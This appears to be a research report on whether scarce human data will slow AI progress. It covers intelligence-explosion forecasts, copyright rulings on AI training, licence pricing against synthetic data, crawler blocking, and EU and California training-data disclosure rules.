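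No published experiment has measured how the handicap changes, but a developer could estimate it by running tests on old techniques. The developer could remove all human writing about one technique from a pretraining collection, have a model generate teaching material from the original paper, and measure how much compute a new model needs to learn the technique. Repeating the test with a later technique that builds on the first, again without human writing about either, would show whether the compute needed rises.

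Forecasters usually extrapolate "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of this progress might come from better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined training methods and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. The training runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, and the tests were fairly easy.

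On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of that gain. If data stopped improving and models kept improving at the same rate, each step would take almost three times as long. To stay within Davidson's limit of a doubling in the time per step, data would have to keep improving at about a quarter of its former rate. Even that may be hard to sustain, because the former rate depended on a large stock of human text to filter and rewrite.

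Limited compute could also hold back a software intelligence explosion, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) judges this effect to be small, having thought in September that it could plausibly prevent acceleration.

### Reed's case for slow data collection

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks that the need for data will slow the research phase itself. AI research includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips for them. Much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed gave the publication Transformer the example of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera, explained the work aloud and answered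 the AI's questions, collecting enough data to begin training would take months. The first attempt to train on it would fail, and researchers would need time to learn how to use such recordings. Reed expects such delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

A software intelligence explosion doesn't require new chips, so the TSMC example is stronger evidence about industry than about algorithms. Research judgement is a better example for Reed's argument, and Davidson partly agrees with him about it.

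In his own essay, Reed goes further and argues that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is good at everything. He reasons that people get good at most things by practising, and AI companies lack the data that would let models practise. Code is an exception because the text is itself the work product. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work, so training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Like Depue, Reed argues that better learning methods can't replace data that doesn't exist.

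Reed doubts that simulation can supply the missing data. A model in a data centre has no way to measure whether it is getting better at a job it has never tried. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Other data exists only after customers, voters or opponents have made their choices, and no simulator can reliably predict those choices. Companies would therefore have to deploy AI throughout the economy, or build their own factories and firms, to get the data.

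Davidson answers that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, began in language processing and now also handles images and sound. An efficient algorithm could learn each job from some 300 years of experience, which 1,000 people could provide by recording their work for four months. Davidson worries more that companies will refuse to share their records, since their know-how sets them apart. An AI company could offer shares in exchange, or train a model for one firm's exclusive use. Once one firm in an industry has adopted AI, the others will find it hard to refuse. Davidson guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

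In reply to this kind of argument, Reed says researchers can't choose the best learning algorithm without testing candidates on varied, real problems. Davidson would test them on very different digital tasks, such as games, accounting software and government IT systems, and on a few real ones. The history of the transformer supports Davidson's view that methods transfer, but it doesn't show how much data they need once transferred, because developers had huge collections of images and sound to train on.

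Self-driving cars are the sceptics' main precedent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as reported in Transformer, compare them with AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours. Self-driving systems also improve through repeated trial and correction, but they have taken decades because safety and other practical concerns limit the speed of each round of learning. Davidson's side points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so a more efficient learner should need far fewer rounds. Greater efficiency would shorten training more than safety testing, since rare accidents show up only after a great deal of driving. The comparison is therefore weak for AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only compute, and strongest for work in which mistakes are dangerous.

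### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be one of the best-known sceptics. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that models have improved mainly through more and better data. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models wouldn't close the gap, because even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data, according to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Each skill also takes the work of at least hundreds of experts.

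That essay left open whether models that learn so inefficiently could still automate AI research. In November, Patel (2026) answered in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that they could. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

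Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and by October 2026 an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models still show little sign of producing deep new questions, but Patel thinks this matters less in AI research. AI companies mainly want methods that measurably work, and trying thousands of ideas is a good way to find them.

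Patel also cites evidence that research is already speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan replied that handing over tasks to AI is a long way from an intelligence explosion. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster, because people still do the work between the tasks.

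Data from OpenAI suggests that pretraining is also speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger models, more training on code and better algorithms would all lower the loss, so the trend alone doesn't show which of them caused the acceleration. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of text had already stalled pretraining, at least for code.

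Patel still treats data as important in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he answers a critic who accused him of assuming that AI would "just automate data". He replies that pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, work that machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. If AI can do those researchers' work, it can improve the data too. This is a good answer for pretraining, but the study behind it covers public pretraining datasets, not the expert demonstrations that Patel had emphasised before. For these demonstrations, his new forecast relies on automated researchers finding a more efficient way to learn.

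Ege Erdil, a co-author of "Sweatshop data is over", expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo, whom he debated in November (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. On AI research alone, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement (*Automating AI Research*, 2026).

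### Which forecasts would shorten

Only Davidson's figures allow a direct calculation of how much time would be saved if human data stopped limiting AI research but still limited work in the physical world.

| Forecast | Author's figures | Change if human data no longer limited research |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, length of the explosion | 7.5 months in the example, up to about 10 at a doubling | Falls to 5 months, a saving of 2.5 to 5 months |
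| Davidson, most work in competitive industries | Within a year of the explosion | No direct change |
| Reed, length of the takeoff | Several years longer than in the fast scenarios | Shortens, but he doesn't say how much of the delay comes from research |
| Clark, AI research without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Probability rises by an unstated amount |
| Kokotajlo, superintelligence | 2027 | Little or none, since AI 2027 already assumes that synthetic data is enough |
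| Patel, best experts in every field | By 2030 | Little or none, since he already expects AI to automate the research |
| Erdil, full automation | Median of 2040 | No figure for the part due to data |

The largest saving could come before the explosion, when Davidson thinks data might cause significant delay but gives no estimate. Patel's forecast of expertise in every field could even be too early under this assumption, because surgery and many trades involve physical skills. Erdil's estimate is for full automation, which also includes physical work.

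Reed's forecast depends on scarcity, since it would be much weaker if developers could easily get records of every kind of work. Davidson's claim that progress would keep accelerating depends on neither scarcity nor use, because it concerns a stage at which models no longer need human examples. But reaching that stage depends on use, because Davidson expects models to match human researchers by training on millions of human-written posts and billions of lines of human-written code.

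## Copyright, licences and access to the web

Owners of text can sue a developer for copying their work, charge it for a licence, or keep its crawlers off their websites. Whether the developer is liable for copying depends on its use of the text, but the owners' power to bargain over the price of a licence depends largely on how scarce the text is.

### How American judges have treated training

US law generally forbids copying a protected work without permission but makes an exception for fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Developers copy whole works when they assemble a training dataset, so they need the fair use exception.

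In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training, two days apart. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared training a model to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, reports that he called training "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it put the books to a new purpose. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library, which Alsup ruled was not fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he added, though he did not need the rule to decide the case, that pirating a book that was otherwise available infringes copyright even if the developer trains on it at once and then discards it.

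Thirteen authors brought a similar suit against Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, ruled for the company because the authors "made the wrong arguments" and had no evidence for the right one. He expected training on copyrighted works without permission to be illegal in many circumstances.

The judges disagreed most about harm to the market for books.

| Harm claimed | Alsup | Chhabria |
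|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the book | The authors did not allege it | Would count, but Meta's model gave at most 50 words |
| Authors lose fees for training licences | Does not count | Does not count |
| AI-written works flood the market | Does not count | Counts, but the authors offered no real evidence |

Alsup thought competition from AI-written books was no different from competition from schoolchildren who had learned to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time. He expected AI-written books to have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales, but thought they might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. The Authors Guild objects in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that Alsup dismissed market harm before the two sides had finished gathering evidence.

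Chhabria reasoned that the claim about lost licence fees is circular. Anyone who copies a work without paying deprives its owner of a fee for that copying, so if the lost fee counted as harm, owners would win this part of every case.

Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that a court approved the settlement in July 2026. The payment compensates authors for past downloads and does not license future training, so switching to synthetic data afterwards could not have reduced it.

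### The first appeal

In September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, and it sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS had not made fair use of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The case concerned 2,243 headnotes.

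ROSS could have written its training questions from ten million public-domain court opinions, but the headnotes were quicker to use. The court responded that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging, which would directly contradict both California judges. But Brinsa's more detailed account gives the narrower reason that ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Jahner (2026) also pointed out before the hearing, in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that ROSS's tool produced no text of its own and that headnotes involve relatively little creativity.

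Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS threatens chatbot makers too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

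The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, still pending in November 2026, are the obvious place to present the evidence of direct substitution that the authors suing Meta lacked. The New York Times will have that evidence if it proves its allegation that ChatGPT can reproduce the newspaper's articles almost word for word.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no general fair-use defence, but a 2019 directive lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court held that these rules allowed LAION, a nonprofit that builds image datasets, to download a photographer's picture, partly because the website's opt-out was not machine-readable.

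In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, a German society that licenses music. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, that the memorised lyrics counted as copies, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover them.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on the image generator Stable Diffusion, in a suit by the picture agency Getty Images. The judge held that a model which does not store the pictures it learned from is not an "infringing copy" of them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The two courts disagreed partly because GEMA could show lyrics coming out of the model.

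In December 2024 the British government proposed an opt-out exception like the EU's. Writers and musicians campaigned against it, and in a March 2026 report the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

### The most a buyer will pay

A developer will pay no more for a licence than the cheapest substitute costs. Suppose some publishers offer it a trillion tokens of ordinary articles, and a model can generate text for $0.50 per million tokens. A trillion generated tokens would cost $500,000. If they are as useful as the articles, the publishers can't charge more than that. If it takes three generated tokens to replace one human token, the limit rises to $1.5 million.

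That calculation leaves out the cost of training on the extra tokens. If *r* is the number of generated tokens that replace one human token, *g* the cost of generating a token and *t* the cost of training on one, the highest price worth paying for a human token is

p = r × g + (r − 1) × t

Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating the token with a model of the same size, so *t* in this example is about $1.50 per million tokens.

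| Generated tokens per human token | Cost of generating | Cost of extra training | Highest price for a trillion human tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 million | None | $0.5 million |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| 40 | $20 million | $58.5 million | $78.5 million |

The prices are invented, but the ratio of 40 is close to the one in Kim and colleagues' megadocs experiment. Extra rewrites brought diminishing gains in that experiment, so a developer that already relies heavily on generated text would probably need more of it to replace the next human page, which would make that page worth more.

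Even the highest figure is small when divided among the publishers. A publisher that owned a billion of the trillion tokens, or about 8,000 books of 100,000 words each, could ask for at most $4,500 at a ratio of three and $78,500 at a ratio of 40.

Most authors had little bargaining power even before synthetic data became good, because the cheapest substitute for one novel is usually another novel. Judge Alsup accepted that Anthropic did not need any particular book. A shortage of text helps authors mainly if they bargain together, as songwriters do through GEMA.

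A strong legal claim can't raise the price of a future licence above what the work is worth to the developer. Suppose a developer expects a one-in-ten chance of owing $3,000 for using a book without permission. It would pay up to $300 to remove that risk if the book were worth at least that much to it. If $10 of generated text would do the same job, it would leave the book out. A developer that has already copied the book can't avoid the legal risk this way.

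### What generated text can't replace

The price limit applies only where a substitute exists, and generated text is no substitute for new facts. For example, a model can't write an accurate report of an election held after its training ended.

News publishers can sell AI developers reporting that generated text can't replace, but this advantage is often brief. Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so once several outlets have reported an election result, a developer can get it from the cheapest. A publisher can ask for a higher price when nobody else has the information, as with an investigation, a specialist database or decades of local reporting.

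Books are also valuable because they are "long but consistent", as one of Meta's expert witnesses put it, which makes them useful for training a model to handle long passages. This advantage may shrink as the long texts that models generate improve. A distinctive work will keep its advantage longer if users ask for that work or its author specifically.

### How substitutes could affect fair use

Better synthetic data could also affect who wins in court, in two opposite ways.

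To assess market harm, Chhabria would compare the market for books with what it would have been if developers had trained models without copyrighted books. He thought the copying mattered because plenty of evidence showed that training on books makes models more creative and better at long texts. But if a model trained only on out-of-copyright and generated text could write competing novels just as well, authors would lose those sales anyway. The copying would then have caused little of the harm, which could help the developers' case.

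But developers also defend copying whole books as reasonably necessary for training, and that defence weakens as alternatives improve. ROSS lost partly because it had a free alternative, though the Third Circuit also found almost no new purpose in its tool. For chatbots, this is probably the smaller effect, because both California judges accepted the copying of entire books once they had found that training served a new purpose.

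### Data derived from protected works

Some developers hope that synthetic data will free them from copyright altogether. Lee (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI* (Cornell Law Review), notes that vendors already advertise this benefit and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised synthetic data as a way to build stronger models without relying on copyrighted material. Lee agrees that this can work in theory, but with substantial qualifications.

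A company could train one model on novels, have it write a million new stories, and train a second model only on those stories. The legal argument for the second model is that copyright protects expression, not ideas, facts or style, so if the stories repeat none of the novelists' wording, plots or characters, the model has learned from nothing the novelists own. The stories may not belong to anyone else either, because US law gives no copyright to text that an AI wrote with minimal human creative input. And if training the first model was fair use, there was no infringement to carry over to the second.

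Lee's main objection is that synthetic data may only move the infringement to an earlier stage. All synthetic data ultimately derives from real data, and text or images that stay too close to the original may themselves infringe. He gives the example of altering a copyrighted photograph of an aeroplane by turning the plane ninety degrees. A model trained on the altered picture may also infringe, so the risk depends on how far the synthetic data departs from its source.

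The ROSS case supports this objection, although people wrote the derived data. A contractor used headnotes to frame the questions in about 25,000 memos. ROSS trained on the memos and never directly on the headnotes, but that did not protect it. On appeal, ROSS didn't contest that the contractor had copied headnotes or that ROSS was responsible for the copying. But the judgment covered only questions whose wording was very close to a headnote and very different from the underlying opinion. It doesn't show that a developer would be liable for text that used the same legal points in new words.

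Rewriting web pages carries a copyright risk because the developer has to copy each page to give it to the model, and a light rewrite may keep much of the author's expression. Generating textbook-style text carries less risk, unless the model has memorised a passage and repeats it. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model that has memorised protected text is a copy of that text, so a company that used such a model in Germany to generate data might be liable even before the model produced any.

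The hardest case is a company that trains a generator on pirated books, trains a second model on the generator's stories, and then deletes the generator. The company would remain liable for the downloads, but its right to keep the second model might depend on the judge. Alsup assessed each set of copies separately, and under that approach the stories would probably be lawful even though the downloads were not. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with their final purpose. That helped Meta, but a court that treated the whole process as one project might also decide that the second model was a product of the piracy.

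Synthetic data can reduce future liability, especially if it differs greatly from its sources and comes from a lawfully trained model, but it doesn't remove liability for what a developer copied to make it.

### Blocking crawlers and charging them

Website owners can act without going to court. Many publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, though most large companies say they respect it.

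The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, measured how quickly such restrictions spread across 14,000 web domains that supply widely used training datasets. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reported that within a year, robots.txt files began barring AI crawlers from at least 5% of the text in C4, a popular collection of cleaned web pages, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

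If every developer obeyed restrictions on this scale across the whole stock of text, the exhaustion date would move only a little. By the formula used earlier, it would come about three weeks sooner with a loss of 5% of the stock, four and a half months sooner with 28%, and eight months sooner with 45%. The loss of quality could matter more, because the best-maintained sites block crawlers most. Developers can also keep using copies they made before a site began blocking, so blocking mainly affects new writing.

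In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets websites charge them. When a crawler requests a page, the website can reply with a price, and the crawler's owner decides whether to pay. At one cent a page and an average of about 1,750 tokens per page, a million tokens would cost about $5.70. In the invented example, ordinary text would be worth less than that if three generated tokens could replace one human token, and far more if it took 40.

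Technical barriers can also strengthen a legal claim. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 for circumventing technical protections. US law treats circumvention and copying as separate wrongs, so fair use may not excuse circumvention.

AI companies also crawl the web to answer users' questions with current information. A publisher can charge for that access whether or not the company trains on the page, so this income doesn't depend on whether human training data is scarce or used at all.

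### What developers still buy

Developers continue to pay for human writing. Google agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp at more than $250 million, and Amazon's 2025 deal with The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year licensing deal at $5,000 a book, with half going to the author. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft.

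The news deals are poor evidence of what training text is worth, because they also let the buyers show articles or summaries to users. Book prices are easier to compare. Eight 100,000-word books together contain about a million tokens.

| Source of a million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| Eight books at HarperCollins's licence price | $40,000 |
| Eight books at the Anthropic settlement's rate | About $24,000 |
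| Eight used books, at an invented $10 each including scanning | $80 |
| Web pages at an invented one cent each | $5.70 |
| Generated text, at the invented price used above | $0.50 |

The settlement's rate is compensation for piracy, not a market price, but it shows how much more a developer can owe for pirating a book than it would have paid to buy one.

Developers have bought used books in bulk, which is cheaper and faster than licensing. It also appears to be lawful, since Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, take them apart, scan them and train on the scans. Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up because it proved harder than expected, according to the ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

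If used books cost roughly $80 per million tokens, developers are paying far more for them than for the same amount of generated text. They must think the books add something, whether better writing, rarer facts or more variety. But an author earns nothing when someone resells a used copy, so strong demand for human writing doesn't guarantee its authors any income.

### What each condition would change

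The table shows which remedies and payments would survive under each of the three conditions for human data to stop being a bottleneck.

| Remedy or payment | Human text no longer limits pretraining | Human tasks no longer limit post-training | Models need no human data at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for past copying | No change | No change | No change |
| Duty to license protected works for training, where the law imposes one | Still applies, but developers may choose fewer works | Little change | Nothing left to license |
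| Price of ordinary text for training | Falls towards the cost of generated text | Little change | Falls to nothing |
| Price of news for live answers | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Refusal to supply text for training | Loses most of its force, except for new facts and distinctive works | Little change | Loses all its force |

The first condition would weaken authors' bargaining power the most, without changing developers' liability. A court could still order a developer to stop using certain books or even to destroy a model. But a developer with good substitutes could comply by training a new model without those books, so authors who threatened to seek such an order would settle for less.

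The second condition matters less here because developers obtain most expert work by contract, and the specialists agree to its use before they produce it. It could still reduce demand for textbooks with worked solutions.

Under the third condition, developers would no longer need training licences. They would still owe damages for any earlier copying that infringed copyright, unless the time limit for bringing a claim had passed.

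Governments could make payments to authors less dependent on the scarcity of human data by setting the price themselves. In December 2025 a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for a share of their revenue. Cheap generated text would not reduce that share, although a developer that used no protected works would presumably owe nothing.

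## Disclosure and provenance rules

A novelist who wants to sue over a training dataset, or claim a share of a licence fee, first has to know that the dataset included their book. Developers have rarely volunteered this, so the European Union and California now require them to describe their training data. The EU also requires AI systems to mark the text, pictures and sound they generate. Synthetic data complicates both kinds of rule, because a developer may train on text generated by a model that itself learned from human writing.

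### What the EU requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data, even if they give the model away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in.

The Commission gives five purposes for the summary. It should help copyright owners enforce their rights, and help people whose personal data a developer has used enforce theirs. It should let companies that build products on a model check how diverse its training data is, which affects discrimination and the treatment of smaller languages. It should help researchers study the model's limits and risks. It should also let users and other companies learn whether a developer trained on their data or on the outputs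 of their models.

The summary has to cover every stage of training. The developer ticks one of three boxes for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion and a dataset as large as the whole effective stock of 300 trillion would all go in the top box. The total also combines human and synthetic text, so a forecaster couldn't use it to work out how close developers are to running out of human text. The policy group Open Future had proposed exact figures for size and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling on broad ranges.

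The rest of the form goes through the sources of data, some in much more detail than others.

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from its owners | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
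| Pages the developer crawled | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it |
| Anything else, such as labels from paid workers | A description |

The developer ranks domains by how much content it took from each. If it crawled 20 million domains, it would have to name the top 2 million. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of the disclosure rule. A developer might, for instance, read it as covering only the top domains that together supplied a tenth of the content, which would make the list far shorter.

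Owners of unlisted sites can ask a developer whether it used their pages, but the Commission only recommends that the developer answer. A developer can avoid listing any sites by training on Common Crawl's archive instead of running its own crawler, because the archive counts as a public dataset.

### Distillation, rewritten pages and self-play

Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data that a developer makes or commissions to train a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The Commission's examples are distillation and AI feedback in RL. The section doesn't cover using AI to "clean or enrich data". The developer must name any general-purpose model on the market that produced the data and link to that model's own summary, if it has one. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the developer must provide some information, such as a general description of their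 training data. It must give that description only if it knows what the data was, and only to the extent needed to let people exercise their rights or to stop developers from evading the rest of the form.

Distillation fits this definition well. A developer that trained its model on a rival chatbot's answers would have to name the rival model. DeepSeek distilled V4 from specialist models that it had trained itself. If those models were unreleased, DeepSeek would have to provide information about them, but under the template it could judge how much it needed to disclose about their training data. What a developer must report also depends on how it gets the data. If it downloads a public collection of another model's answers, it reports the collection as a public dataset, and that part of the form doesn't require the model's name.

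Rewritten web pages are harder to classify. A developer might crawl a million recipes, have a model rewrite them and train a new model only on the rewritten versions. The new model would learn directly from another model's output, which suggests that the rewritten recipes belong in Section 2.5. But the developer could argue that it had merely enriched its recipes. The Commission's examples of enrichment include text descriptions of images, which are also model-written text that another model may learn from, so knowing that a model wrote the text isn't enough to classify it. Most rewriting falls somewhere between correcting spelling, which is presumably cleaning, and writing a new encyclopedia article, which presumably isn't.

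The summary may also omit the original recipes. Developers must list crawled domains if they used the content "for the training of the model", and the new model was not trained on the original pages. Section 2.5 can require a description of the data that trained the rewriting model, but that model only received the recipes as input. A court or regulator could still decide that the developer used the recipes for training indirectly. The owner of a recipe site would have a strong argument that any other reading defeats the purpose of the summary.

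The disclosure rules are ambiguous about self-play scored by a verifier. Absolute Zero trains a single model on its own output and checks the answers with Python, which isn't an AI model. On a literal reading, there is no "other" model, so the developer has nothing to report. But the first question in Section 2.5 is whether the developer created AI-generated data to train the model, and the answer is yes. R-Zero, which trains two copies of a model, and a system like J-Zero, in which an AI judge provides the feedback, are more likely to count as using an "other" model.

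Any exercises that people wrote to start the process belong in other parts of the form. The form has no field for the verifier, although the verifier's scoring rules may influence the finished model more than many of the datasets developers must name.

### Enforcement and the first summaries

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and if they can't recover some of the information, they may explain the gap instead. According to the European Commission's guidance, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. The office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the summary is adequate but doesn't check whether a developer used a particular book or picture.

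The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes them as the Commission's first use of its new powers and lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. It adds that the questions on copyright and transparency went especially to companies that had not published summaries or joined earlier voluntary talks.

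Few developers published summaries of their training content before enforcement began. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 points, covering how much information each contained and how easy it was to use.

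The Swiss model Apertus scored highest for transparency, at 93%, and Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, at 33%. On synthetic and other data, Phi-4 scored 9%, even though Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on generated text. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 60%, partly because the company had left out one field and put its contents in the next. The other three scored 100%. A perfect score doesn't necessarily mean a detailed account, because a developer that reports no synthetic data has little else to fill in. The researchers also couldn't compare the documents with the actual training data.

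The number of public summaries had risen sharply by August. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a follow-up from Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 39 summaries and scored 38 of them. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. About 20 models that needed a summary appeared to have none.

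No company had listed the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions, so website owners couldn't check whether their pages were included. Descriptions of synthetic data were also vague, even though there were dedicated fields for them. The threat of fines seems to have persuaded companies to publish documents, but these don't yet contain enough detail for an outsider to act on.

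### California's simpler question

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary covering 12 topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any personal information or protected works, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data. Developers must also state whether they used synthetic data in development.

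Because this last question has no "another model" condition, it avoids the difficulties in the EU definition. But the answer also reveals much less.

| Training method | What an EU summary would reveal | What a California summary would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The other model's name, or some information about it if it is unreleased | Use of synthetic data |
| Rewritten web pages | The rewriting model's name, unless rewriting counts as enrichment | Use of synthetic data, or the reason for processing the pages |
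| Self-play | Possibly nothing, if the model learns only from itself | Use of synthetic data |

Almost every large developer can now give the same answer about where its training data comes from. OpenAI's California summary lists synthetic data, public material, partners' data, and information from users and human trainers. The summary covers OpenAI's systems together, so readers can't tell which sources OpenAI used to train each model.

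xAI sued in December 2025 to have the law struck down. It argues that California is forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that publishing trade secrets amounts to taking its property. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force. The appeal is only about temporary relief, and no court has finally decided whether the law is constitutional.

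The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting California. The brief argues that big technology companies control most information about how their systems work. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. The strength of this objection depends partly on scarcity, since the list is most useful to rivals when good sources are hard to find. If models could generate equally good data, rivals would gain less from xAI's list, although they might then want its method of generating data.

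### Records, watermarks and labels

Provenance information describes where a particular page, picture or dataset came from and what has happened to it since, whereas a summary describes a whole collection. It can be records that a developer keeps, signals inside the content, or visible notices.

A useful record for a web page would include its address, the date of collection, any licence and every later change. For generated text, it would also identify the model, the prompt and any documents the model rewrote. Some of this can be stored in a file's metadata, but the metadata is lost when someone copies the words into another file.

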